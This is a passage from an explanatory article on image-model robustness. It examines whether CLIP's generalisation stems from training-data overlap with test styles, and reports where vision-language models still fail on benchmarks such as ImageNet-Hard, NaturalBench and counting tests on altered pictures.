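where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.40 becomes 0.30. The program does this for every weight separately, and the result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Here it can work because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, so corresponding weights still do similar jobs.

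Hwang and colleagues tested this remedy in their experiment with eight datasets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the ViT-B/16 models.

| Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | +1.3 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | −5.5 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| CLIP's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −18.1 | −2.0 |
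| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −21.6 | −2.0 |

Averaging turned a loss into a gain for the ImageNet-21K model and roughly halved the loss for the web-trained models. Those models still lost about 20 points, probably because fine-tuning had moved their weights so far that averaging kept much of the damage. A smaller α would keep the network closer to the original, but the network would learn less of the new task, and users have to tune α for each case. Averaging four versions of the LAION-2B network, including two fine-tuned with methods that discourage forgetting, reduced its loss a little further, to 17.9 points.

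Training only the last layer protected the web-trained models best because it leaves the encoder unchanged, but such a model usually does worse on the new task.

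## Have the new models learned to generalise, or have they seen such images before?

A network trained on ImageNet-1K has seen very few drawings, so a test on sketches measures how well it generalises to a new style. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including many drawings. A high score on the same sketches could mean that CLIP generalises well to new styles, or only that its training data already included this one.

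Hendrycks and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an earlier model had improved because it had seen renditions or because it had seen more pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K had hardly improved results on ImageNet-R, but pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5 to 24.2 percent. Instagram contains renditions, but the Instagram collection was also about 70 times the size of ImageNet-21K.

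CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained networks has four main possible explanations: learning from captions, the size of the training set, near-copies of the test images in the training data, and other training images in the same style as the test images. The last is called domain contamination.

### Captions, size or the choice of images

Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually do better on other test sets too, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure called effective robustness. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ImageNet-trained model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its ImageNet accuracy, and then calculated

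effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Most ImageNet-trained models are about 12 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while CLIP models are about 6 points less accurate. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is therefore about 6 points.

Dataset size alone doesn't seem to raise effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

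Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions by training models on the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the researchers could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these image-text pairs in the same way as CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the image-text training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

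However, these networks were weak. The one trained on captions scored only 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, and a real benefit from captions could be hard to detect at such low scores.

A second experiment avoids this problem by removing the text from a dataset that does make CLIP robust. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues started with an encoder trained on the images alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They labelled 1.7 million images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, then fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, so training without a language model achieved nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

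The wording of the class descriptions didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Nor did its method of training by comparison, since other networks had used it on ImageNet without becoming more robust. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images matters most. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

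This conclusion doesn't explain what about the images helps. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test images that also appeared in the training data. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 percent of the sketches that had duplicates there, but only 35 percent of those with no similar image there.

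That difference doesn't prove that the copies helped, because a very typical sketch of a dog will have many lookalikes on the web and also be easy to recognise. The group therefore removed the lookalikes and trained new models.

They measured similarity by the cosine similarity between the vectors that a CLIP image encoder gives two pictures. For each test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION image x for which

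similarity(x, t) > similarity(t, its closest ImageNet training picture)

The group started with 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each test set, they pruned this data so that no remaining LAION image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own training images were, then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
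| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 43.99% | 43.73% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.33% | 22.99% |

The accuracy lost to pruning is small compared with CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the pruned CLIP model would get about 14 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, 31 points less than the pruned model. For ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, few images had to be removed, because LAION holds few photographs that resemble the test images more closely than ImageNet's do.

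But this method leaves most drawings in place. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the pruning removes close matches but keeps less similar sketches of dogs and sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that removing a whole style would require a classifier that could recognise it. When several of the same researchers later built one, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4 percent of the most heavily pruned training set, or about 12 million images.

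### Training without drawings

To build that classifier, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had one annotator sort 19,000 random LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous images, using the same texture-based rules as for the test sets. Two other annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the first annotator's labels for 93 percent of them.

The group trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, starting from a large CLIP model. They kept one for natural images and one for renditions, and set each classifier's threshold so that 98 percent of the validation images it accepted were of the right kind. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers found only 41 percent of the natural images and 35 percent of the renditions. From 200 million LAION images, the group extracted 57 million natural ones, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions,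 called LAION-Rendition, and left out the remaining 64 percent.

They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs (including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet) and on seven sets of renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet styles).

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
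| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was little more than half as high, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

The group also compared effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, because an average over five sets could hide a loss on the harder photographs. On these three sets, the LAION-Natural model matched models trained on ordinary LAION images. Exposure to drawings therefore explains much of CLIP's gain on renditions but not its gain on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

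The gain on hard photographs probably comes from the variety of web photographs, which include many scenes that ImageNet's annotators would have passed over. No experiment here isolates that cause, but the choice of web images matters. OpenAI and an open-source group each trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 400 million web images, and the two models score almost the same on ImageNet (63.4 and 62.9 percent). OpenAI's model is 10 points better on ImageNet-A, and the open-source group's model, trained on LAION, is 7 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI has not released its dataset, so outsiders can't check why the models differ.

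Two weaknesses in the LAION-Natural experiment could bias its result in opposite directions. First, the group didn't control which objects the images showed. Removing renditions may also have removed most pictures of a triceratops, for example, so part of the loss could come from missing objects rather than missing style. Second, a precision of 98 percent still allows more than a million misfiled images among 57 million. If some of those were drawings, a model that had seen none might do even worse.

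### Is the generalisation an illusion?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization". For renditions, they are right that a web-trained model's score on ImageNet-R is poor evidence that the model can handle a style it has never seen.

But training on photographs does help a model recognise drawings, so "illusion" is too strong if it suggests that nothing carries over. Guessing would score at most 0.5 percent on the rendition sets, which have between 200 and 1,000 classes, but the model trained on natural images averaged 22 percent. The more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The group itself summarises the results more mildly, concluding that CLIP does generalise slightly, but much less than researchers had assumed.

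The experiment was also small. A ViT-B/32 is a small model by current standards, and some of the best encoders of 2025 learned from 5 to 10 billion images. The relative loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which is some reason to expect a similar loss with larger training sets. But 10 billion images is about 175 times as many as 57 million, and a much larger encoder might learn features that carry over better.

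Comparisons with people are complicated too, because most people see drawings from early childhood. In that respect, a CLIP model trained on both drawings and photographs is closer to an ordinary adult than a network trained only on photographs. But one child raised almost without pictures could still name line drawings, so people may need far less experience with drawings than CLIP does.

Someone sorting a museum's paintings has no reason to mind that the model has seen paintings before. Where the model's ability comes from matters when the images are in a style that is rare on the web, because ImageNet-R is then a poor guide to how well the model will do. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore calls for harder tests that better approximate unfamiliar data.

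### Recognising a sketched dog after seeing sketched cats

A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, might recognise a sketch of a dog. This is called compositional generalisation, because the model combines a class and a style that appeared only separately in its training data. It could explain why removing close matches reduced CLIP's performance so little, since CLIP could still learn from sketches of other things.

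In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by controlling which classes appeared in which styles. They trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs mixed with images from DomainNet, kept the training sets similar in size, and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
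| --- | --- |
| Photographs, with almost nothing else | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet instead | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed 10.6 points, or 43 percent, of the 24.8-point gap between the first and last rows, even though the training data included no DomainNet sketches. However, the sketches weren't entirely new in style, because the other styles included clip art and quick drawings, which also consist largely of lines and flat shapes.

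Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that when the sketches in training show only a limited set of classes, the model can learn that every sketch belongs to that set, and will then misclassify sketches of anything else. To check this, they used sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9 percent, which closed 70 percent of the gap.

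This supports the idea that CLIP can learn about sketches in general from sketches of other objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest it did so in the near-duplicate experiment, but say other causes are possible.

Generalisation clearly failed for quick drawings. A model trained on all the other styles and on quick drawings of some classes correctly classified 50.7 percent of quick drawings from those classes, but only 1.7 percent from the rest. The researchers first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style and might have led the model to treat quick drawings as a separate category. With captions that never mentioned a style, accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7 percent.

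They then compared the neurons that mattered most for the same class in different styles. Quick drawings shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles than the other styles shared with one another. The network seems to process quick drawings in a largely separate way, so what it learned about a class from photographs and paintings did little to help it recognise quick drawings of that class.

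In the same experiment, CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers trained on a similar mixture of styles, and Kempf and colleagues think the richer information in captions may be the reason. This possible benefit from captions qualifies Fang and colleagues' result, but the mixture of styles made a large difference for both kinds of model.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Web photographs have their own spurious cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that most tests of CLIP's robustness were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead.

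They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled each background by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the rest and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The model recognised 97.62 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.91 percent of those on grass, and 87.76 percent of vultures in the sky but 41.84 percent of those in trees.

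| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 (the filter) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |

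Training the ViT-B/16 on five times as much data of the same kind hardly reduced the drop. Larger models and more carefully filtered data, such as DFN-2B, helped much more.

Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet-trained models lose less accuracy between the two groups than CLIP models do, and conclude that CLIP does not always generalise better. But they chose the groups by a CLIP model's accuracy, which favours this result because it makes the test hardest for models that share that model's weaknesses. ImageNet-A is similarly hardest for networks like ResNet-50. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but it can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general.

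Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that the background causes most of the drop. They divided each photograph into regions with similar features and hid one region at a time from a CLIP ViT-B/16 to see which contributed most to its answer. The model got 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones wrong. The background was mainly responsible for 6.23 percent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26 percent of those on hard ones, or about 2.0 and 3.4 percent of all photographs in each group. By this count, background errors explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

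This method probably understates the effect of the background. Suppose a model calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear. The evidence for "bear" is in the animal, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even if the grass had made the model choose "brown bear" over "polar bear".

Changing only the background is a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of it may come from the editing, which can also damage the object.

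The animals also differ between CounterAnimal's groups. A flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that isolating the animal from its background left the drop in accuracy almost unchanged for some strong CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. For those models, pose or some other difference in the animals must explain much of the drop.

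*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP with simple classifiers on another set of spurious cues and found that CLIP was more robust, especially the larger CLIP models. Some of those cues came from known quirks of existing datasets, so this comparison may favour CLIP, just as CounterAnimal favours ImageNet models. CLIP did much worse than the simple classifiers when a class name had two meanings or a picture contained misleading text. Classifiers without a text encoder mostly avoid both problems.

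## Which ordinary images still defeat vision-language models?

CLIP can only compare a picture with names that someone supplies. From here on, "vision-language model" means a model that takes a picture and a question and answers in words. The best image encoders of 2025 recognise more than 90 percent of the photographs in ImageNet-A, but a vision-language model built on such an encoder can still answer questions about these photographs incorrectly.

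### From an image encoder to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A connector then converts each vector v into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. In the simplest case it is a single matrix W and a constant b:

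u = W · v + b

The language model receives the converted vectors together with the question. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the probability

P(next token | picture, question, answer so far)

Developers usually combine a pretrained image encoder with a pretrained language model, then train the combination on captioned images and sample questions with answers. The encoder may therefore recognise an object that the language model has never learned to name. The language model has also learned from text that dogs have four legs, and it can give that answer whatever the picture shows.

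### Why early models trailed their own encoders

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what ordinary ImageNet photographs showed and counted an answer as right if it contained the official class name.

| Model | Accuracy without a list of classes | Accuracy with all 1,000 names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 22.8% | |
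| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.5% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | | 74.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 uses this CLIP model as its encoder, yet it scored 52 points lower. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model that answers "dog" when the label is "Norfolk terrier" gets no credit. The group then scored every class name by the probability LLaVA assigned to it, adjusting for how probable the name was without the picture. LLaVA's accuracy rose to 47.6 percent, still 27 points below CLIP's.

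The information missing from LLaVA's answers was still present inside the model. A simple classifier trained on the features in LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for one trained on CLIP's own features. LLaVA could also learn to give the answer in words. When Zhang and colleagues retrained only the connector, using ImageNet's labels written as text, LLaVA reached 85.7 percent.

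The main cause of these errors was a lack of training examples that linked pictures to names. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7 percent of photographs from classes named more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0 percent from classes named fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes did not vary with how often they were named in LLaVA's data, and LLaVA's no longer did after it trained on ImageNet. On three other datasets, training with captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as training with explicit labels.

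Models that fail to name an object also answer questions about it less accurately. To measure this, the group had GPT-4 write questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet's classes, such as where the animal in a photograph comes from. The finished test has 2,000 questions, all of which GPT-4 could answer when told the object's name but not without it. When GPT-4 was shown the photograph instead of the name, it got 61.2 percent right. LLaVA improved by 11.8 points on these questions after training on ImageNet labels together with its usual data. Training on ImageNet alone made it worse, because it lost some of its ability to answer questions.

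### Newer models and corrected labels

A year later, *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) still found that GPT-4o and its competitors were not close to the best specialist models on any standard vision task it tested, including classification. Wrong labels account for part of that gap.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They left out most of the animal species that only experts can tell apart. The annotators listed every ImageNet object in each photograph, and a model could get credit for naming any of them.

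| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The corrections narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 to 7.7 points. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had probably picked up some of their quirks, which the vision-language models had less opportunity to learn. The new scores are slightly too high for every model. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for the 4.3 percent of photographs that contained no ImageNet object, which adds less than a point to GPT-4o's score. The annotators also saw suggestions from existing models while they worked.

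The form of the question affects accuracy more than the labels do. On a sample of 625 photographs with the original labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6 percent of the time when it chose between the correct name and three random ones. Its accuracy fell to 90.7 percent when the three wrong names were ones that a good classifier tends to confuse with the correct one, and to 74.7 percent when it chose from all 1,000 names. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify an object unaided.

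All these photographs come from the ordinary ImageNet dataset. If a model's answers on them are less accurate than its encoder's classifications, the gap could be wider on ImageNet-A, where the encoder's evidence for the object is often weaker. A vision-language model may therefore do poorly on ImageNet-A even if its encoder scores well.

### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard to test what remains difficult when framing isn't the problem. They collected images that a CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified at all 324 zoom settings they tried. The images came from ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects.

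They began with 13,925 images and removed 295 that were obviously impossible, such as a black rectangle labelled "great white shark". Annotators then voted on 3,133 doubtful images and eliminated 2,280 of them. Finally, they dropped 370 with labels from overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", leaving 10,980.

Few of these images are ordinary photographs. CLIP's failure rates imply that the starting pool contained roughly 5,600 sketches, 1,300 ObjectNet photographs, 600 ImageNet photographs, 240 renditions from ImageNet-R and 120 photographs from ImageNet-A. Most of the remaining 6,100 images were probably artificially corrupted pictures, because the only other source, ImageNetV2, consists of ordinary photographs that CLIP seldom gets wrong at every setting. By this rough count, unmodified photographs made up perhaps a sixth of the pool.

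The first scores, from 2023, were low. CLIP got 1.86 percent, because the set contains only its failures, and a version that takes larger inputs got 2.02 percent. ResNet-50 got 14.74 percent and ViT-B/32 got 18.52 percent. The best model, EfficientNet-L2 with 800-by-800-pixel inputs, got 39.0 percent, compared with 88.4 percent on ordinary ImageNet. A language model compared EfficientNet-L2's wrong answers with the labels and classified 60.6 percent of the pairs as unrelated, such as "llama" and "plectrum".

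Newer models have probably passed that score, but wrong labels make higher scores less meaningful. Taesiri and colleagues estimated from their own inspection that 14.7 percent of the labels were wrong, while the later audit in *Hard or Mislabeled?* put the share as high as 44 percent. If the true share lies between these estimates, a model that named every object correctly would score between 56 and 85 percent. To score higher, it would have to repeat some of the dataset's wrong labels.

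### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea of a natural adversarial example to question answering. Each example pairs an unmodified photograph with a question that is easy for people but not for models.

Its developers started with captioned photographs and looked for pairs that CLIP mixes up. Let S(i, t) be the similarity that CLIP computes between photograph i and caption t. Two photographs with their captions form a confusing pair if

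S(i₁, t₁) < S(i₁, t₂) or S(i₁, t₁) < S(i₂, t₁)

so that CLIP prefers a wrong caption for the first photograph or a wrong photograph for the first caption. In the first collection they searched, they kept pairs that both CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, got wrong. This produced about 2,000 pairs, and annotators discarded around 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.

ChatGPT then wrote the questions from the captions alone. For yes-or-no questions, it had to write one with the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed:

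| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

Some of ChatGPT's questions failed because it had not seen the photographs. For one pair, it asked whether the motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Two annotators checked every combination of question and photograph, and the developers kept only those for which both annotators chose the expected answer. With a second collection of photographs, this gave 7,600 combinations in English, some of them multiple-choice. Another 2,400 are in Chinese and Hindi.

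With this arrangement, a model that guesses from the question alone gives each question the same answer for both photographs, so exactly one of the two answers is right. It scores 50 percent on single answers and never gets all four in a group right. A model that always answers "yes" does no better. Random guessing would get all four right 6.25 percent of the time ((1/2)⁴ = 1/16).

Older tests did not prevent models from answering questions without using the images. GPT-3.5, trained on only the questions and answers from several of these tests, sometimes matched a LLaVA model that had also trained on the images. On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

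| Viewer | Single answers right | All four right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

Much of the early models' trouble came from giving both photographs the same answer. If a model's four answers in a group were independent, a model with single-answer accuracy a would get all four right at a rate of a⁴. That rate is 22.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5, well above its actual 14.8 percent, and 44.3 percent for GPT-4o, which scored 39.6 percent. For o3 it is 55.0 percent, almost exactly its actual score, which suggests that o3 had little of the earlier models' tendency to repeat an answer. The match isn't proof, because some groups are harder than others, which raises the rate of fully correct groups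 and could hide a remaining tendency.

The developers tested the habit directly by forcing each model to give each possible answer to exactly two of the four combinations. GPT-4o's score for whole groups rose from 40.5 to 75.6 percent. Part of the gain comes from this extra hint, which would not be available outside a test. Only six such divisions are possible, so a guess would now be right one time in six. The rest of the gain shows that GPT-4o often had better evidence about which photograph fitted a question than its separate answers revealed.

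NaturalBench may also be harder for models that use CLIP's image encoder, since tests filtered with one model tend to be harder for related models. Molmo and Qwen2-VL each have a version built on the language model Qwen2-72B. Molmo, which uses CLIP's encoder, answered every question correctly in 29.3 percent of groups, compared with 36.9 percent for Qwen2-VL, which doesn't use it. The two models also differ in training, so the encoder may explain only part of the gap.

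Even the strongest models tended to struggle with comparisons and with the direction something faces. One example question is whether two people are looking the same way. In 2025, o3 was still 37 points behind people, though the leading models of late 2026 have probably closed some of that gap.

### When expectation overrides sight

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, looked for cases where a model answers from memory. They used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals and to alter the logos on cars and shoes, and wrote programs to change flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Human reviewers rejected any picture that was poor or debatable. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

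Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right every time on a sample of unaltered pictures. Their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent on the altered pictures and 2.12 percent on the altered animals. About three-quarters of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

Vision-language models' encoders mostly captured the change, since a simple classifier trained on their features could tell the number of legs with 95.26 percent accuracy. Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent, which suggests that the familiar scene made the usual answer more likely. Asking the models to double-check made little difference.

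These pictures are edited, so they are not strictly natural images. Some reliance on expectation is also reasonable, because a fifth leg in a real photograph usually does belong to a second dog. To use invented numbers, if the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 100 to 1, but the model's learned expectation favours four over five by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds are 100 to 1 for four legs.

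That defence weakens if a model gives the usual answer even after a warning. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. Each pair showed the same subject twice, once with the usual number of some part and once with a different number. The models chose from four answers, mostly with reasoning switched off.

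| Viewer | Usual number | Changed number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | | 64.6% |

When the models miscounted on the changed pictures, they gave the usual number 77 percent of the time. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points. Letting four of the open models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average.

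The figures for people are majority votes of 25 annotators, who saw each picture for a few seconds, so an individual would probably score lower. Vo and colleagues report that people working against a time limit scored from about 45 to 96 percent on the pictures in their study. Even so, the gap on *CounterCount* is far too large for voting alone to explain.

It found that models gave the usual number in 64 to 67 percent of the pictures with a part missing, but in only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. The missing-part result is relevant to ordinary photographs because, although real animals with five legs are very rare, three-legged dogs and chairs or toys that have lost a part are not.

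More training on counting has so far helped only narrowly. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models counted the parts of animals almost perfectly when nothing in the picture was unexpected, but scored zero on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. After training on simple computer-drawn creatures with varying numbers of legs, they scored between 22 and 35 percent on the altered animals. The benefit did not carry over reliably to other objects.

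### Seeing the evidence without using it

A similar gap appears with unedited photographs. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. They counted an answer as right if the model listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant. Five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a single confident answer at least 95.8 percent of the time.

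The group then told the models to list the visible candidates before answering. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 89 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4-mini handled only 45 percent and Mistral Small 15 percent. The models often named several cars of different colours and then settled on one. Marking the objects on the picture helped most models very little. Combining the marks with explicit steps (inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, then decide) brought all five models to between 87 and 91 percent. They remained at least 99 percent accurate on photographs with only one candidate, so they had not simply become more hesitant.

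Whether a single answer counts as a failure is debatable, since a person asked about "the car" might reasonably assume the questioner means the nearest one. The result is more convincing as evidence of where errors arise, because a model that has just listed a red car and a blue one has clearly detected both.

### Harder tests from 2026

Newer models have improved most at reasoning about what they see. *VRIQ* (2026) uses puzzles made with natural images, and compares three frontier models of 2026, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, with 17 others:

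| Kind of puzzle | 17 other models | Three frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd one out | 44.3% | 88.6% |
| Completing a grid | 46.0% | 85.4% |
| Continuing a sequence | 44.3% | 79.0% |
| Rotating a figure | 35.2% | 63.2% |
| Visualising in three dimensions | 36.7% | 53.5% |
| Average | 41.3% | 73.9% |

The frontier models lead in every row, but their advantage is smallest where the answer depends on how an object looks from another side. A model can get a puzzle wrong by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly, so these scores don't cleanly separate the two.

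For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students collected questions that seemed easy but that the leading chatbots of October 2025 got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro later answered 66.9 percent of the picture questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7 percent, although the two did equally well on questions without pictures. There were only about 43 picture questions, so this gap could be due to chance. No model exceeded 60 percent on tasks such as counting objects in an image. Because the students chose questions that chatbots had got wrong, these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

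Tasks that require careful scanning remain far harder. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on 85 items, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. The 17 kinds of task include counting regions and connected shapes, which people rarely need to do with a photograph. The test is good evidence that frontier models cannot reliably trace a picture piece by piece, but it provides little evidence about how well they recognise what is in it.

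The developers of these models have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what the best systems could do by the end of 2026. The pattern across the tests is more likely to last than the exact figures. Vision-language models have become much better at naming common objects in photographs, and they less often repeat an answer regardless of the picture. They have improved more slowly on exact counts, unexpected details and unfamiliar viewpoints.

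### Does zooming help?

Many current models can run a program that crops and enlarges part of a picture. This should help when a detail is too small for the encoder. Shrinking a photograph from 3,840 pixels wide to 384 reduces a sign 60 pixels wide to 6 pixels, and its text is lost. Cropping around the sign first keeps all 60. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes two tests that target this problem, V* Bench and HR-Bench, which use tiny details in crowded scenes and very large images.

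Some newer models reduce the loss without a tool, by dividing a large picture into tiles or using more patches for larger pictures. Enlarging a picture can also introduce errors, because it resamples the pixels. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that some resampling and geometric distortions lowered open models' accuracy by up to 34 points, more than many changes that look worse to people.

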